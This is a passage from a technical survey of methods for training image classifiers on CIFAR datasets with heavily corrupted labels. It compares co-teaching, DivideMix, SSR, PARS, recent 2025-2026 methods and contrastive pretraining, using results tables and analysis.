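The "extremely noisy labels" in the title of the co-teaching paper are 45 percent pair flipping and 50 percent symmetric noise. With ten classes and the exclusion convention, the correct label under 50 percent symmetric noise is still 44 percentage points more common than any wrong one, so this noise is mild compared with the 80 and 90 percent benchmarks. The scores below, from 2018, are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs. F-correction is an older method that estimates the transition matrix and uses it to adjust the loss.

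| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.3% | 48.9% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| F-correction | 84.6% | 59.8% | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| Self-paced MentorNet | 80.8% | 71.1% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Co-teaching | 82.3% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 41.4% |

At 50 percent noise on CIFAR-10, co-teaching improved accuracy by 25 points over standard training. Self-paced MentorNet, which selects examples with only one network, gained 22. Selection therefore accounts for most of co-teaching's improvement, and the exchange of examples between its two networks accounts for about three points. At 20 percent noise, F-correction beat both selection methods.

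Han and colleagues also measured label precision, the share of selected labels that are correct. On CIFAR-10, co-teaching and MentorNet both picked out correct labels, but co-teaching had higher precision. On MNIST with symmetric noise, their precision was the same, yet co-teaching was slightly more accurate (91.3 against 90.1 percent at 50 percent noise), so cleaner selection does not fully explain the benefit of a second network. Decoupling, which ignores the loss and trains on images on which two networks disagree, selected labels no cleaner than the dataset as a whole.

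The size of the gain also depends on the point in training at which the methods are compared. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran co-teaching at 50 percent noise with a newer network, and for every method kept the version that did best on a held-out tenth of the training set. On CIFAR-10, co-teaching reached 87.6 percent and plain cross-entropy 77.4, which reduced the advantage to about 10 points. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 64.1 and 46.8, and the advantage was about as large as in the original paper. Much of co-teaching's original lead on CIFAR-10 therefore came from preventing the late collapse in accuracy, which stopping early also prevents.

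### Dropping more or fewer examples

If τ equals the true share of wrong labels, every wrong label the method keeps takes the place of a correct one. Dropping more examples should give a cleaner but smaller selection. Han and colleagues tested this on MNIST.

| Share dropped, relative to the noise rate | Accuracy at 20% noise | Accuracy at 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 94.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.75 times | 96.3% | 82.0% |
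| Equal | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| 1.25 times | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 1.5 times | 99.4% | 79.4% |

At 50 percent noise, dropping 62.5 percent of the examples instead of 50 percent raised accuracy by seven points, so many of the remaining wrong labels must have been near the cut-off. How quickly the method reached its final drop rate hardly mattered, since accuracy was between 91.2 and 92.2 percent under all nine schedules.

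Dropping 75 percent of the examples lowered accuracy to 79.4 percent. Han and colleagues suggest that too little training data remained. That seems unlikely, because a quarter of the MNIST training set is still 15,000 digits. A network that classified eight digits almost perfectly and never predicted the other two would score just under 80 percent. The corresponding pair-flipping run scored 69.5 percent, which would fit three missing digits. The strict cut-off may therefore have removed whole classes that were slightly harder than the rest, but Han and colleagues do not report the accuracy for each digit, which would settle the question.

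### What happens at 80 and 90 percent

Two networks that train on each other's selections become more similar. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the difference between the outputs of two co-teaching networks on MNIST and found that it shrank steadily. Once the networks agree, exchanging examples has no effect, and co-teaching becomes self-paced MentorNet. In their remedy, Co-teaching+, the networks first discard every image on which they predict the same class, then exchange low-loss examples from the rest. This raised accuracy from 37.1 to 41.2 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, at 50 percent symmetric noise.

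The filter hurts accuracy when few labels are correct. Li and colleagues reran Co-teaching+ under the replacement convention for their 2020 comparison. Each table cell gives the best and last accuracy.

| Dataset and stated noise | Correct labels | Cross-entropy | Co-teaching+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 55% | 79.4% / 57.9% | 85.7% / 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 28% | 62.9% / 26.1% | 67.4% / 45.5% |
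| CIFAR-10, 90% | 19% | 42.7% / 16.8% | 47.9% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 20.8% | 19.9% / 8.8% | 27.9% / 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% / 3.5% | 13.7% / 8.8% |

At 50 percent noise, Co-teaching+ nearly eliminates the late collapse. At 80 percent, its accuracy falls 22 points from its best epoch to the end of training, and its best accuracy is less than five points above that of ordinary training. MentorNet reaches 49.0 percent on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise under the harder exclusion convention, a figure Li and colleagues copy from the original paper.

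A more recent rerun in *Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable still. At 80 percent noise on CIFAR-10, co-teaching scores 28.1 percent and Co-teaching+ 22.3, against 27.3 for standard training. The two reruns of Co-teaching+ differ by 23 points even in last accuracy, so its score at this noise rate depends heavily on the implementation. Neither rerun comes near DivideMix's last accuracy of 92.9 percent.

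In *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) attribute the weakness of Co-teaching+ under extreme noise to its disagreement filter, which leaves very few examples in each batch. Their method, JoCoR, instead encourages the two networks to agree. It trains both on a joint loss that includes a penalty for differing predictions, and selects the examples on which this loss is small. They reason that two networks are unlikely to agree on the same wrong label. On MNIST at 80 percent noise, JoCoR scored 84.9 percent, co-teaching 79.7 and Co-teaching+ 58.9, with large variation between runs for Co-teaching+. At 50 percent noise, JoCoR and Co-teaching+ both beat co-teaching by at least six points. Pushing the networks apart and pulling them together both helped at that noise level, so the results give little support to the idea that diversity between the networks is what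 matters.

### Why discarding runs short

Selection gets harder at high noise even if the network ranks examples just as well. Suppose a cut-off keeps 80 percent of the correct labels and 20 percent of the wrong ones. If half the labels are correct, 80 percent of those it keeps will be correct. Under 90 percent replacement noise on CIFAR-10, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by more than four to one, so slightly more than half of the labels it keeps will be wrong.

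A stricter cut-off selects a higher proportion of correct labels but fewer images. If it kept 40 percent of the correct labels and 4 percent of the wrong ones, about 70 percent of the selection would be correct, but only 5,400 of the 50,000 images would remain. Even perfect selection would leave only 9,500 images on CIFAR-10 and about 55 per class on CIFAR-100. Real rankings are worse at this noise rate than at 50 percent because the network that produces them is less accurate. Training on a poor selection then makes the network worse at selecting images in the next epoch.

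Setting τ to the stated noise rate can make the shortage worse. At τ = 0.9, co-teaching keeps 13 images from a batch of 128, although on average 24 images in the batch have correct labels under the replacement convention.

The *Jump-teaching* results suggest that bad selection, more than lack of data, caused the failure at 80 percent noise on CIFAR-10. Ji and colleagues train one network, using the selection it made in an earlier epoch instead of its current one. They found that a network's selections in different epochs overlap less than those of two networks trained side by side, so its earlier selections are a better check on its current ones than a second network's would be. In their test of small-loss selection at 80 percent noise, exchanging selections between two networks worked only slightly better than having a network use its own current selection, while the delayed selection worked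 much better than both.

They also stop ranking examples by total loss. Instead, each class gets a code of many plus and minus ones, and extra layers learn to predict the code from the image. The method accepts a label if the errors are spread evenly over the parts of that label's code, or if the network's prediction already matches the label. At 50 percent noise on CIFAR-10, delayed selection alone raised accuracy from 59.9 to 69.3 percent, the new criterion alone to 72.7, and both together to 84.9.

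The full method reached 84.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise, even though it discarded the images it rejected. The roughly 14,000 correct labels in that dataset are therefore enough to train a fairly good classifier if a method can find them. On CIFAR-100, with about 104 correct labels per class, it reached only 40.0 percent, well below DivideMix's 59.6. Discarding images lowers accuracy more there, because the rejected images contain information about what the class looks like that the label noise did not corrupt.

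### Hard images with correct labels, easy images with wrong ones

Low loss indicates a correct label on average, but not for every image. Suppose a correctly labelled cat is photographed from an odd angle, and the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.05. The loss is 3.00. An airplane above the sea that is mislabelled "ship" has a loss of just 0.51 if the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.6, so small-loss selection would keep the airplane and drop the cat.

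Dropping hard but correctly labeled images narrows the range of each class that the network sees. *Self-Filtering* (2022) places the problem at the boundaries between classes, where correctly labeled examples have large losses and mix with mislabeled ones. Instead of a single loss, it uses how much the predictions for an image fluctuate during training. *Late Stopping* (2023) trains for longer and counts the epochs until the network first predicts an example's label consistently.

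Pan and colleagues found that, among images with high loss, hard images differ from mislabelled ones in how the predicted probabilities change during training. They trained on CIFAR-10N, in which human annotators mislabelled about 40 percent of the images, and looked only at images with a high average loss over the first 30 epochs. For correctly labelled dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, though it was still low. For cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog". Their method, Confidence Tracking, records the gap between the probability of the labelled class and that of each other class in every epoch, and accepts the label if a statistical test indicates that all the gaps are growing.

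They combined this test with a selector that divides examples into low-loss and high-loss groups. Averaged over four kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, the share of correct labels that the selector kept rose from 69 to 82 percent. Test accuracy rose by 1.2 points under 50 percent symmetric noise, by 2.5 under human errors and by 3.6 under 40 percent asymmetric noise. The plain loss already separates correct from wrong labels fairly well when errors are random. When many images of one class share the same wrong label, the network learns that label almost as quickly as a correct one, so the losses of correctly and wrongly labeled images overlap more.

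Wrong labels that are easy to learn are a more serious problem, because selection keeps them and the network then trains on them. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, give the airplane over the sea as a real case from CIFAR-10. They took a version of the dataset with 40 percent instance-dependent noise and sorted its 20,000 mislabelled images by how early a network learned the wrong labels. They then trained new networks on the 30,000 correctly labelled images plus one group of 4,000 mislabelled ones. The noise rate was about 12 percent each time, but the earliest-learned group lowered test accuracy the most. In a second version with 20 percent noise, 54 percent of the early-learned mislabelled images lay closer, in the network's last hidden layer, to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their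 true class, compared with 5 percent of the other mislabelled images.

Better selection rules help much less with such errors than with random ones. Yuan and colleagues compared ways of selecting 60 percent of the examples in CIFAR-10 with 40 percent label noise, including one based on how early the network learns each label.

| Selection rule | Symmetric: wrong labels kept | Symmetric: accuracy | Instance-dependent: wrong labels kept | Instance-dependent: accuracy |
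|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 10.4% | 83.0% | 11.1% | 82.9% |
| Learned early | 4.6% | 89.4% | 12.5% | 83.1% |
| Learned early, with Early Cutting | 4.9% | 89.7% | 12.1% | 84.3% |

Yuan and colleagues added a step called Early Cutting, which rechecks the early-learned examples with the network from a later epoch. It removes those for which the later network confidently predicts a different class and small changes to the pixels barely affect the loss. Under instance-dependent noise, where the label errors depend on the image, it removed 300 more examples, 91 percent of them mislabelled, and gained 1.2 points. Switching from small loss to early learning cut the wrong labels by more than half under symmetric noise but slightly increased them under instance-dependent noise. Yuan and colleagues warn that under severe noise their method may mistake hard, correctly labelled images of rare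 classes for mislabelled ones.

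## Relabelling with semi-supervised learning: DivideMix and its successors

Small-loss selection discards an image along with its label, even though only the label is suspect. Semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, can keep the image. It treats the image as unlabelled and replaces the suspect label with the network's own prediction.

DivideMix gains a lot of accuracy from images that a selection method would discard. On CIFAR-10 at 80 percent replacement noise, Feng and colleagues trained a network on only the correctly labelled images, as a perfect selection method would, and it reached 87.9 percent accuracy. DivideMix has to find the correct labels itself but also learns from the other images, and it reached 93.2 percent with the same type of network. A better training recipe might raise the 87.9 percent figure, but with the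 recipes of the time, even perfect selection would have been about five points worse than DivideMix.

M-correction, which Arazo and colleagues published in 2019, was a step in this direction. It keeps every label but gives suspect ones less weight. Nishi, Ding and colleagues, in *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), write its loss for one image in a form equivalent to

loss = −(1 − v) · log p(y) − v · [z(1) log p(1) + … + z(K) log p(K)],

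where y is the given label, v is the estimated probability that it is wrong, and z is the network's own prediction. If v is 0.9, nine tenths of the weight is on what the network already predicts.

### One epoch of DivideMix

DivideMix separates probably clean labels from probably noisy ones more sharply. Li and colleagues train two networks from different random starting weights. Both warm up with ordinary cross-entropy training on all the labels, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100. They learn the common patterns in this stage, before they memorise many individual labels. In every later epoch, each network in turn goes through the following steps.

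1. The method computes the *other* network's loss on all 50,000 training images and fits two bell curves to these losses, one for the low losses and one for the high. This is a two-component Gaussian mixture.
2. Each image gets a number w, the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve. Images with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled.
3. For an image that keeps its label y, the network predicts the class of two randomly cropped and flipped versions. With p as the average prediction, the refined label is w·y + (1 − w)·p.
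4. For an unlabelled image, both networks predict the class of two such versions, and the average of the four predictions becomes the guessed label.
5. The method sharpens every refined or guessed label by squaring each class probability and rescaling the results to add up to one.
6. It blends each image with another from the batch, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportions. The first image gets about 64 percent of the weight on average.
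7. The network updates its weights on the blended images.

The number w in step 2 follows from Bayes' rule. If a is the share of images under the lower curve, and f₁ and f₂ are the heights of the lower and upper curves at an image's loss, then

w = a·f₁ / [a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₂].

The fit estimates a from the losses, so DivideMix, unlike co-teaching, does not need the noise rate to decide how many labels to keep. However, Li and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 at 90 percent noise.

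Steps 5 and 6 come from MixMatch, an earlier semi-supervised method. Sharpening pushes the network towards confident predictions, and blending makes its predictions change gradually from one picture to another. The total loss is

L = L_X + λ_u · L_U + λ_r · L_reg.

L_X is the cross-entropy on images that kept their labels. L_U is the squared difference between guessed labels and predictions on the unlabelled images. Summed over the classes, this difference is at most 2 per image, so a bad guess does limited damage, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. L_reg discourages the network from putting every image in the same class. Li and colleagues set λ_r to 1 and chose λ_u with a small validation set. They used a λ_u of 25 for CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise, 50 at 90 percent, and 150 for CIFAR-100 at both rates.

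In an example with invented numbers, a picture of a cat is labelled "truck". After warm-up, the other network gives "truck" a probability of 0.03, so the loss is 3.5. This is well inside the upper curve, so w is only 0.05 and the method discards the label for this epoch. The four predictions average 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.025 for each other class. Sharpening changes the first two to 0.72 and 0.26. Step 6 then blends the picture with one of a ship in proportions of 64 to 36, which makes the target roughly 0.46 "cat", 0.17 "dog" and 0.36 "ship". The next epoch tests the label "truck" again, because the method divides the original dataset afresh each time.

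If the mixture wrongly gives the same cat a w of 0.7, refinement with the same predictions lowers "truck" to 0.71 and raises "cat" to 0.15, but sharpening then pushes "truck" back up to 0.94. Refinement can never make another class the most probable, since a label that passes the threshold always keeps at least half of the weight. DivideMix therefore corrects a wrong label outright only if it first removes that label.

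### Results and ablations

The table gives best accuracies from 2020, all under the replacement convention and with the same network architecture. Mixup applies only the blending from step 6, to the uncorrected noisy labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.9% | 42.7% | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| Mixup | 71.6% | 52.2% | 30.8% | 14.6% |
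| M-correction | 86.8% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 24.3% |
| DivideMix | 93.2% | 76.0% | 60.2% | 31.5% |

DivideMix also nearly eliminated the late collapse in accuracy. Its final accuracy was within one percentage point of its best in all four columns, whereas accuracy with mixup alone fell from 71.6 to 46.7 percent on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each one added. These are the best accuracies at 90 percent noise.

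| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 76.0% | 31.5% |
| Trained as usual, but only one network answers at test time | 75.5% | 29.9% |
| One network, which divides the data by its own losses | 74.3% | 27.7% |
| No label refinement | 73.7% | 26.9% |
| No augmentation | 73.9% | 26.9% |
| One network, plain division plus MixMatch | 70.1% | 25.0% |

The last row shows the result of little more than DivideMix's central idea, which is to split the data by loss, drop the suspect labels, and run a standard semi-supervised method. This accounts for 27 of the 33 points that DivideMix gained over ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and for 15 of the 21 points on CIFAR-100. Using a second network during training adds 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, and averaging the two networks at test time adds a little more. The second network was also a minor part of co-teaching's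 gain.

Plain division beats M-correction by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise, but by only about one point at 90 percent. Dropping suspect labels therefore seems better than weakening them as long as the division is fairly accurate. At 90 percent noise the division is probably the bottleneck, and the later improvements are consistent with this.

### Stronger augmentation

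Augmentation means altering a training picture at random each time the network processes it. DivideMix uses a weak form, a random crop and flip. Nishi and colleagues added a strong form that also rotates, shears or inverts the picture, using a ready-made set of operations called AutoAugment. Their main finding was that measuring losses and guessing labels works best on weakly altered pictures, where the network is most reliable, while updating the weights works best on strongly altered ones, which are harder to memorise.

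| Augmentation in DivideMix | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 8.0% |
| Weak (the original) | 76.0% | 31.5% |
| Strong | 70.5% | 40.5% |
| Separate strong versions for guessing and updating | 81.8% | 38.9% |
| Weak for guessing, strong for updating | 91.9% | 41.2% |

The CIFAR-10 score rose by nearly 16 points with the same network, noise rate and relabelling scheme, so the low score of 76.0 percent was a poor measure of how much information was left in the labels. The first row also suggests that Li and colleagues' "no augmentation" version, which scored 73.9 percent, kept some of the crops and flips.

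AutoAugment's inventors tuned it for CIFAR-10 with a search on 5,000 correctly labelled images, so using it brings in some outside knowledge. Nishi and colleagues tested whether this mattered by using RandAugment, which has only two settings and needs no such search. Accuracy with RandAugment reached 89.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 36.8 percent on CIFAR-100, so most of the improvement does not depend on the tuned operations.

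The timing of strong augmentation mattered at high noise. When Nishi and colleagues also used it during warm-up, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise peaked at 35.3 percent and ended at 10.0, which is chance. Heavily altered pictures raised the losses of correct labels and lowered those of wrong ones during warm-up, making the two groups harder to separate. At 50 percent noise, the same change raised accuracy slightly. Another variant, which used separate weakly augmented versions of each image for guessing and updating, scored only 36.1 percent on CIFAR-10, although it differs very little from the original. At 90 percent noise, small changes appear to decide whether DivideMix works at all.

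### Relabelling checked by neighbours

SSR reached higher scores with a simpler design. It uses one network, has no warm-up, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the labels it currently trusts. Feng and colleagues alternate between relabelling and selection:

- If the network gives any class a probability above a threshold, 0.8 at high noise, that class becomes the image's label. Otherwise the image has its original label.
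- The method then finds the images whose hidden-layer values are most similar and lets their current labels vote. It trains on the image only if its own label wins the vote, after an adjustment for classes that are common in the dataset.

Like any pooling of many noisy labels, the vote usually favours the correct class, provided most of the neighbours really belong to it. Feng and colleagues report that even a randomly initialised network gives meaningful neighbours, so their method can start without a warm-up.

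At 90 percent noise on CIFAR-10, 19 percent of the starting labels were correct, and over 95 percent of the labels that SSR assigned were correct. At this noise level, SSR reached 94.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.8 percent on CIFAR-100. SSR+, which also trains the network to give similar hidden-layer values to two altered versions of the same picture, reached 95.2 and 66.6 percent. SSR+ scored 96.7 and 79.7 percent at 20 percent noise, so the increase to 90 percent lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, but by 13 on CIFAR-100, where each class has about 55 correct labels at 90 percent noise.

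Better selection explains only part of SSR's result. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent noise, without relabelling or strong augmentation, selecting samples by their neighbours gave a best accuracy of 69.6 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for selection with a Gaussian mixture. The full SSR method reached 95.2 percent at the same noise rate. Relabelling turns a small trusted set into a large one, and strong augmentation helps the network generalise from it, though the test does not separate their contributions.

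Selection is still necessary. When Feng and colleagues trained on every image after relabelling, accuracy fell sharply at 90 percent noise. Without the vote to select images, those the network is unsure about stay in the training set with their original labels, most of which are wrong.

### Learning from what a picture is not

Goel, Jiao and Massiah (2022), in *PARS*, argue that even a suspect label contains some information. If a label is probably wrong, the picture probably does not show that class. They use negative learning, which Kim and colleagues introduced in *NLNL*, with the loss

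loss = −log(1 − p(y)).

This lowers the probability of the labelled class instead of raising it. For the cat labelled "truck", the training signal is "not a truck", which is true but gives little information about which of the other nine classes is right.

PARS splits the images by the network's highest class probability, regardless of the given label. For images above 0.95, it trains on the given label, using a loss that tolerates errors, and on the network's own prediction, or pseudo-label. For images below 0.95, it applies negative learning to the given label and to a random class other than the predicted one. At 90 percent noise, it reached 93.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.1 percent on CIFAR-100.

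The ablations suggest that the pseudo-labels matter far more than the suspect labels. At 90 percent noise, removing the pseudo-labels reduced accuracy to 59.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 21.4 percent on CIFAR-100, while removing negative learning reduced it only to 92.4 and 51.3 percent.

Goel and colleagues also tested how few noisy labels are enough. They kept 10,000 of the CIFAR-100 labels, corrupted them at a rate of 90 percent, and left the other 40,000 images unlabelled. This left about 11 correct labels per class. PARS scored 48.9 percent, DivideMix 8.0, and FixMatch, a semi-supervised method with no defence against wrong labels, 22.0. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, PARS scored 70.3 percent, DivideMix 37.1 and FixMatch 54.9. On CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, PARS scored only four points lower with 10,000 labels than with all 50,000. The two experiments may differ in other ways, however,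 because at 50 percent noise PARS scored a point higher with 10,000 labels than with 50,000.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers stop at 80 percent noise, and several use conditions that make their scores hard to compare with the older ones.

*CA2C* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on the two most probable classes for each image and another on the classes that the image probably does not show. Each network chooses the classes for the other. The experiments use a small seven-layer network and create noise by changing labels to other classes. On CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise, CA2C reached 41.0 percent accuracy and DivideMix reached 29.0. With noise added the same way, the original DivideMix scored 60.0 percent with an 18-layer network, so the smaller network and its training settings lowered DivideMix's accuracy by about 31 points. *Combating Noisy Labels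 through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (January 2026) also uses seven layers but draws the new labels from all classes. Its method, Jo-SNC, scored 43.5 percent, while CA2C scored 33.6 when rerun for that paper.

Other methods rely on a clean set of correctly labelled images. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses one with a 34-layer network and the exclusion convention. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) introduces HRP, which uses 1,000 clean images to estimate how far to trust each label and each prediction. HRP scored 88.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise. The paper describes the noise as flips to other classes, which at this rate would leave no information in the labels. Yet it lists 66.4 percent for DivideMix, which does not train on clean images, so the labels behind DivideMix's score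 probably followed the replacement convention.

*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) improves existing methods by adding TRACE to them. Its highest scores at 80 percent noise come from adding TRACE to ANNE, a 2025 method by Cordeiro and Carneiro. The DivideMix scores in its comparison match the "last" accuracies that the original DivideMix paper reported under replacement.

| Method | Highest symmetric noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Conditions |
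|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR+ (2021) | 90% | 95.2% | 66.6% | 18-layer network |
| PARS (2022) | 90% | 93.6% | 53.1% | |
| CA2C (2025) | 80% | – | 41.0% | Seven-layer network |
| Jo-SNC (January 2026) | 80% | – | 43.5% | Seven-layer network |
| HRP (May 2026) | 90% | 88.2% | – | 1,000 clean images |
| ANNE with TRACE (August 2026) | 80% | 95.9% | 74.2% | |

At 80 percent noise, ANNE with TRACE is the best of these methods, slightly ahead of SSR+, which scored 95.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 71.9 percent on CIFAR-100. At 90 percent, SSR+ still has the highest scores for a network trained from scratch on noisy labels alone. Of the newer methods in the table, only HRP was tested at this rate, and the best competitor that Mao and colleagues list scored 89.4 percent on CIFAR-10. There is little room left for improvement on CIFAR-10 at either rate, but plenty on CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, for which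 few researchers now report results.

### How relabelling confirms its own mistakes

Relabelling, like selection by a single network, is prone to confirmation bias, in which training on a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in it.

Repeated sharpening can quickly enlarge a small lead. Suppose a network shown a picture of a cat gives "dog" a probability of 0.50 and "cat" 0.40, a ratio of 1.25. Squaring the probabilities to sharpen them also squares the ratio, to 1.56. If the network fits this target exactly and the method sharpens each new prediction, the ratio becomes 2.4, then 6.0, then 36, so after four rounds the network is almost certain of "dog". Real networks don't fit each target exactly, and similar pictures with better labels can pull the prediction back, but the loop itself amplifies a wrong lead as readily as a right one.

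Under symmetric noise, the network's top predictions are mostly right as long as it has memorised few of the noisy labels, so a short warm-up gives DivideMix a good basis for relabelling. When the warm-up used strong augmentation, the initial predictions were poor and DivideMix ended at chance accuracy instead of 91.8 percent.

A second network helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, but two networks trained on the same labels will share any mistake those labels tend to produce. SSR's vote has a similar weakness, since the neighbours' labels may contain the same error. SSR can at least undo a relabelling, because an image returns to its original label if the network's confidence drops below the threshold.

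Fan and Li measured how closely predictions can follow wrong labels on CIFAR-100N, where human workers mislabelled about 40 percent of the images. Among the images whose labels seemed most trustworthy based on their loss, the pseudo-label agreed with the human label for 99.7 percent but was correct for only 74.7 percent. Agreement between label and prediction was poor evidence that either was right, because the network had learned its answer from the label.

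They also compared the layers of a network trained with 50 percent symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. In the first group of layers, 29.0 percent of mislabelled images lay closer to the centre of their labelled class than to the centre of their true class. In the last group, 99.7 percent did. The predictions come from these last layers, where the wrong labels have the most influence.

DivideMix and M-correction use one number to weight both the label and the network's prediction, so lowering the label's weight raises the prediction's. TRACE scores the two separately. A label with score s gets a weight of s, and a prediction with score c gets a weight of (1 − s)·c. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.4, the prediction gets 0.36 instead of 0.9, so the image counts for less in training. Across ten noise settings, this raised the average accuracy of four existing methods by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The gain may be small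 because c depends only on the network's confidence, so a confidently wrong prediction still gets a high score.

Mao and colleagues also score labels and predictions separately, but they check both against their clean images, so the loop has an outside reference. At 90 percent noise, the scores became so low that training nearly stalled. Their method avoided learning many wrong answers but learned little from the rest of the data.

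The human errors in CIFAR-100N remain much harder to correct than random ones. ANNE with TRACE reached 78.8 percent on CIFAR-100 with 50 percent symmetric noise, but 66.6 percent on CIFAR-100N, which has 40 percent human errors. SSR+ reached the same 66.6 percent with 90 percent symmetric noise.

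## Features learned without labels, and how little the noisy labels then have to do

Relabelling methods learn what the classes look like from the same noisy labels they are meant to correct, so early mistakes about a class can spoil later corrections. Self-supervised pretraining avoids this by training the network on the images alone and using the labels only after the network has learned to represent similar images in similar ways.

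### Contrastive pretraining

Most of these experiments use SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. It makes two randomly altered versions of every picture in a batch, for example by cropping, recolouring and blurring. The network turns each version into a list of numbers, its features. Training pulls the features of the two versions together and pushes those of different pictures apart. For one version, the loss is

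loss = −log [exp(s₊/t) / Σ exp(s/t)],

where s₊ is the similarity between its features and those of its partner, the sum runs over the similarities to the partner and to all the other pictures in the batch, and t is a fixed setting.

No label appears in this formula, so wrong labels cannot affect the features. In *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels*, Zhou, Ge and Wu (2021) could therefore pretrain one pair of networks for each CIFAR dataset and reuse it at every noise rate.

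The loss pushes pictures of two different cats apart just as it does pictures of a cat and a truck. Even so, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) found in *SCAN* that a picture's nearest neighbours in the feature space mostly belong to its class. They suggest that the network has too little capacity to store everything about a picture. Because it has to recognise the picture after changes of colour and framing, it keeps high-level properties, which pictures of the same kind of object tend to share. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows that on CIFAR-10 the altered versions of each picture gather together early in training, and that for most of the remaining time the pictures increasingly group by class.

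### Contrast to Divide

In *Contrast to Divide*, Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2022) pretrained a network with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs on the CIFAR training images, then ran DivideMix on the noisy labels. Their method, C2D, uses the same images and labels as DivideMix. They kept the replacement convention but cut the warm-up to five epochs, trained for 360 epochs instead of 300, and lowered the threshold for keeping a label from 0.5 to 0.03. The table gives best accuracies.

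| Method | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-10, 95% | CIFAR-100, 90% | CIFAR-100, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, 18 layers | 52.2% | – | 14.6% | – |
| DivideMix, 18 layers | 76.0% | – | 31.5% | – |
| Pretraining, then mixup, 34 layers | 87.5% | 74.0% | 55.5% | 43.6% |
| C2D, 18 layers | 93.6% | 89.2% | 58.7% | 38.9% |
| C2D, 50 layers | – | – | 64.3% | 49.1% |

At 90 percent noise on CIFAR-100, C2D beat DivideMix by 27 points with the same network. Pretraining appears to account for most of this gain. Mixup does not identify wrong labels, yet after pretraining it came within about three points of C2D, although with a larger network. On CIFAR-10, finding and replacing wrong labels still added six points.

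Zheltonozhskii and colleagues also compared networks during warm-up on CIFAR-100. They measured how well the loss separated correct labels from wrong ones, and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's features with clean labels. Without pretraining, both measures peaked together and then declined, and the peak was lower at higher noise. Choosing a better warm-up length therefore cannot solve the problem. The pretrained network exceeded these peaks after one epoch. At 90 percent noise on CIFAR-10, a two-dimensional map of DivideMix's features after warm-up shows dogs and deer blending into the surrounding classes, while the classes are further apart in C2D's features.

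With good features, not knowing which labels are correct lowers accuracy surprisingly little. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues trained MixMatch, the semi-supervised method inside DivideMix, with only correct labels, as many as the noisy CIFAR-100 dataset contained. At 90 percent noise, with 50 layers and the same pretraining, MixMatch reached 66.1 percent accuracy, less than two points above C2D.

### Memorisation after pretraining

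Pretraining protects the features only until training on the labels begins. In *Twin Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels*, Huang, Zhang and Shan (2023) use a contrastive loss and the labels at the same time, without separate pretraining. With 90 percent label noise, their full method reached 89.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.5 percent on CIFAR-100. When they removed the parts that detect and correct wrong labels, accuracy fell to 20.6 and 6.8 percent, so the contrastive loss alone did not stop the noisy labels from ruining the classifier.

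Pretrained features slow the memorisation of wrong labels. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent noise. A randomly initialised network began to fit the wrong labels within a few epochs, while a pretrained one took much longer. To explain this, they examined how small changes to the weights alter the outputs across many images. Pretraining greatly weakened the minor patterns of change, which a network uses to fit individual labels, but hardly improved the match between the main patterns and the true classes.

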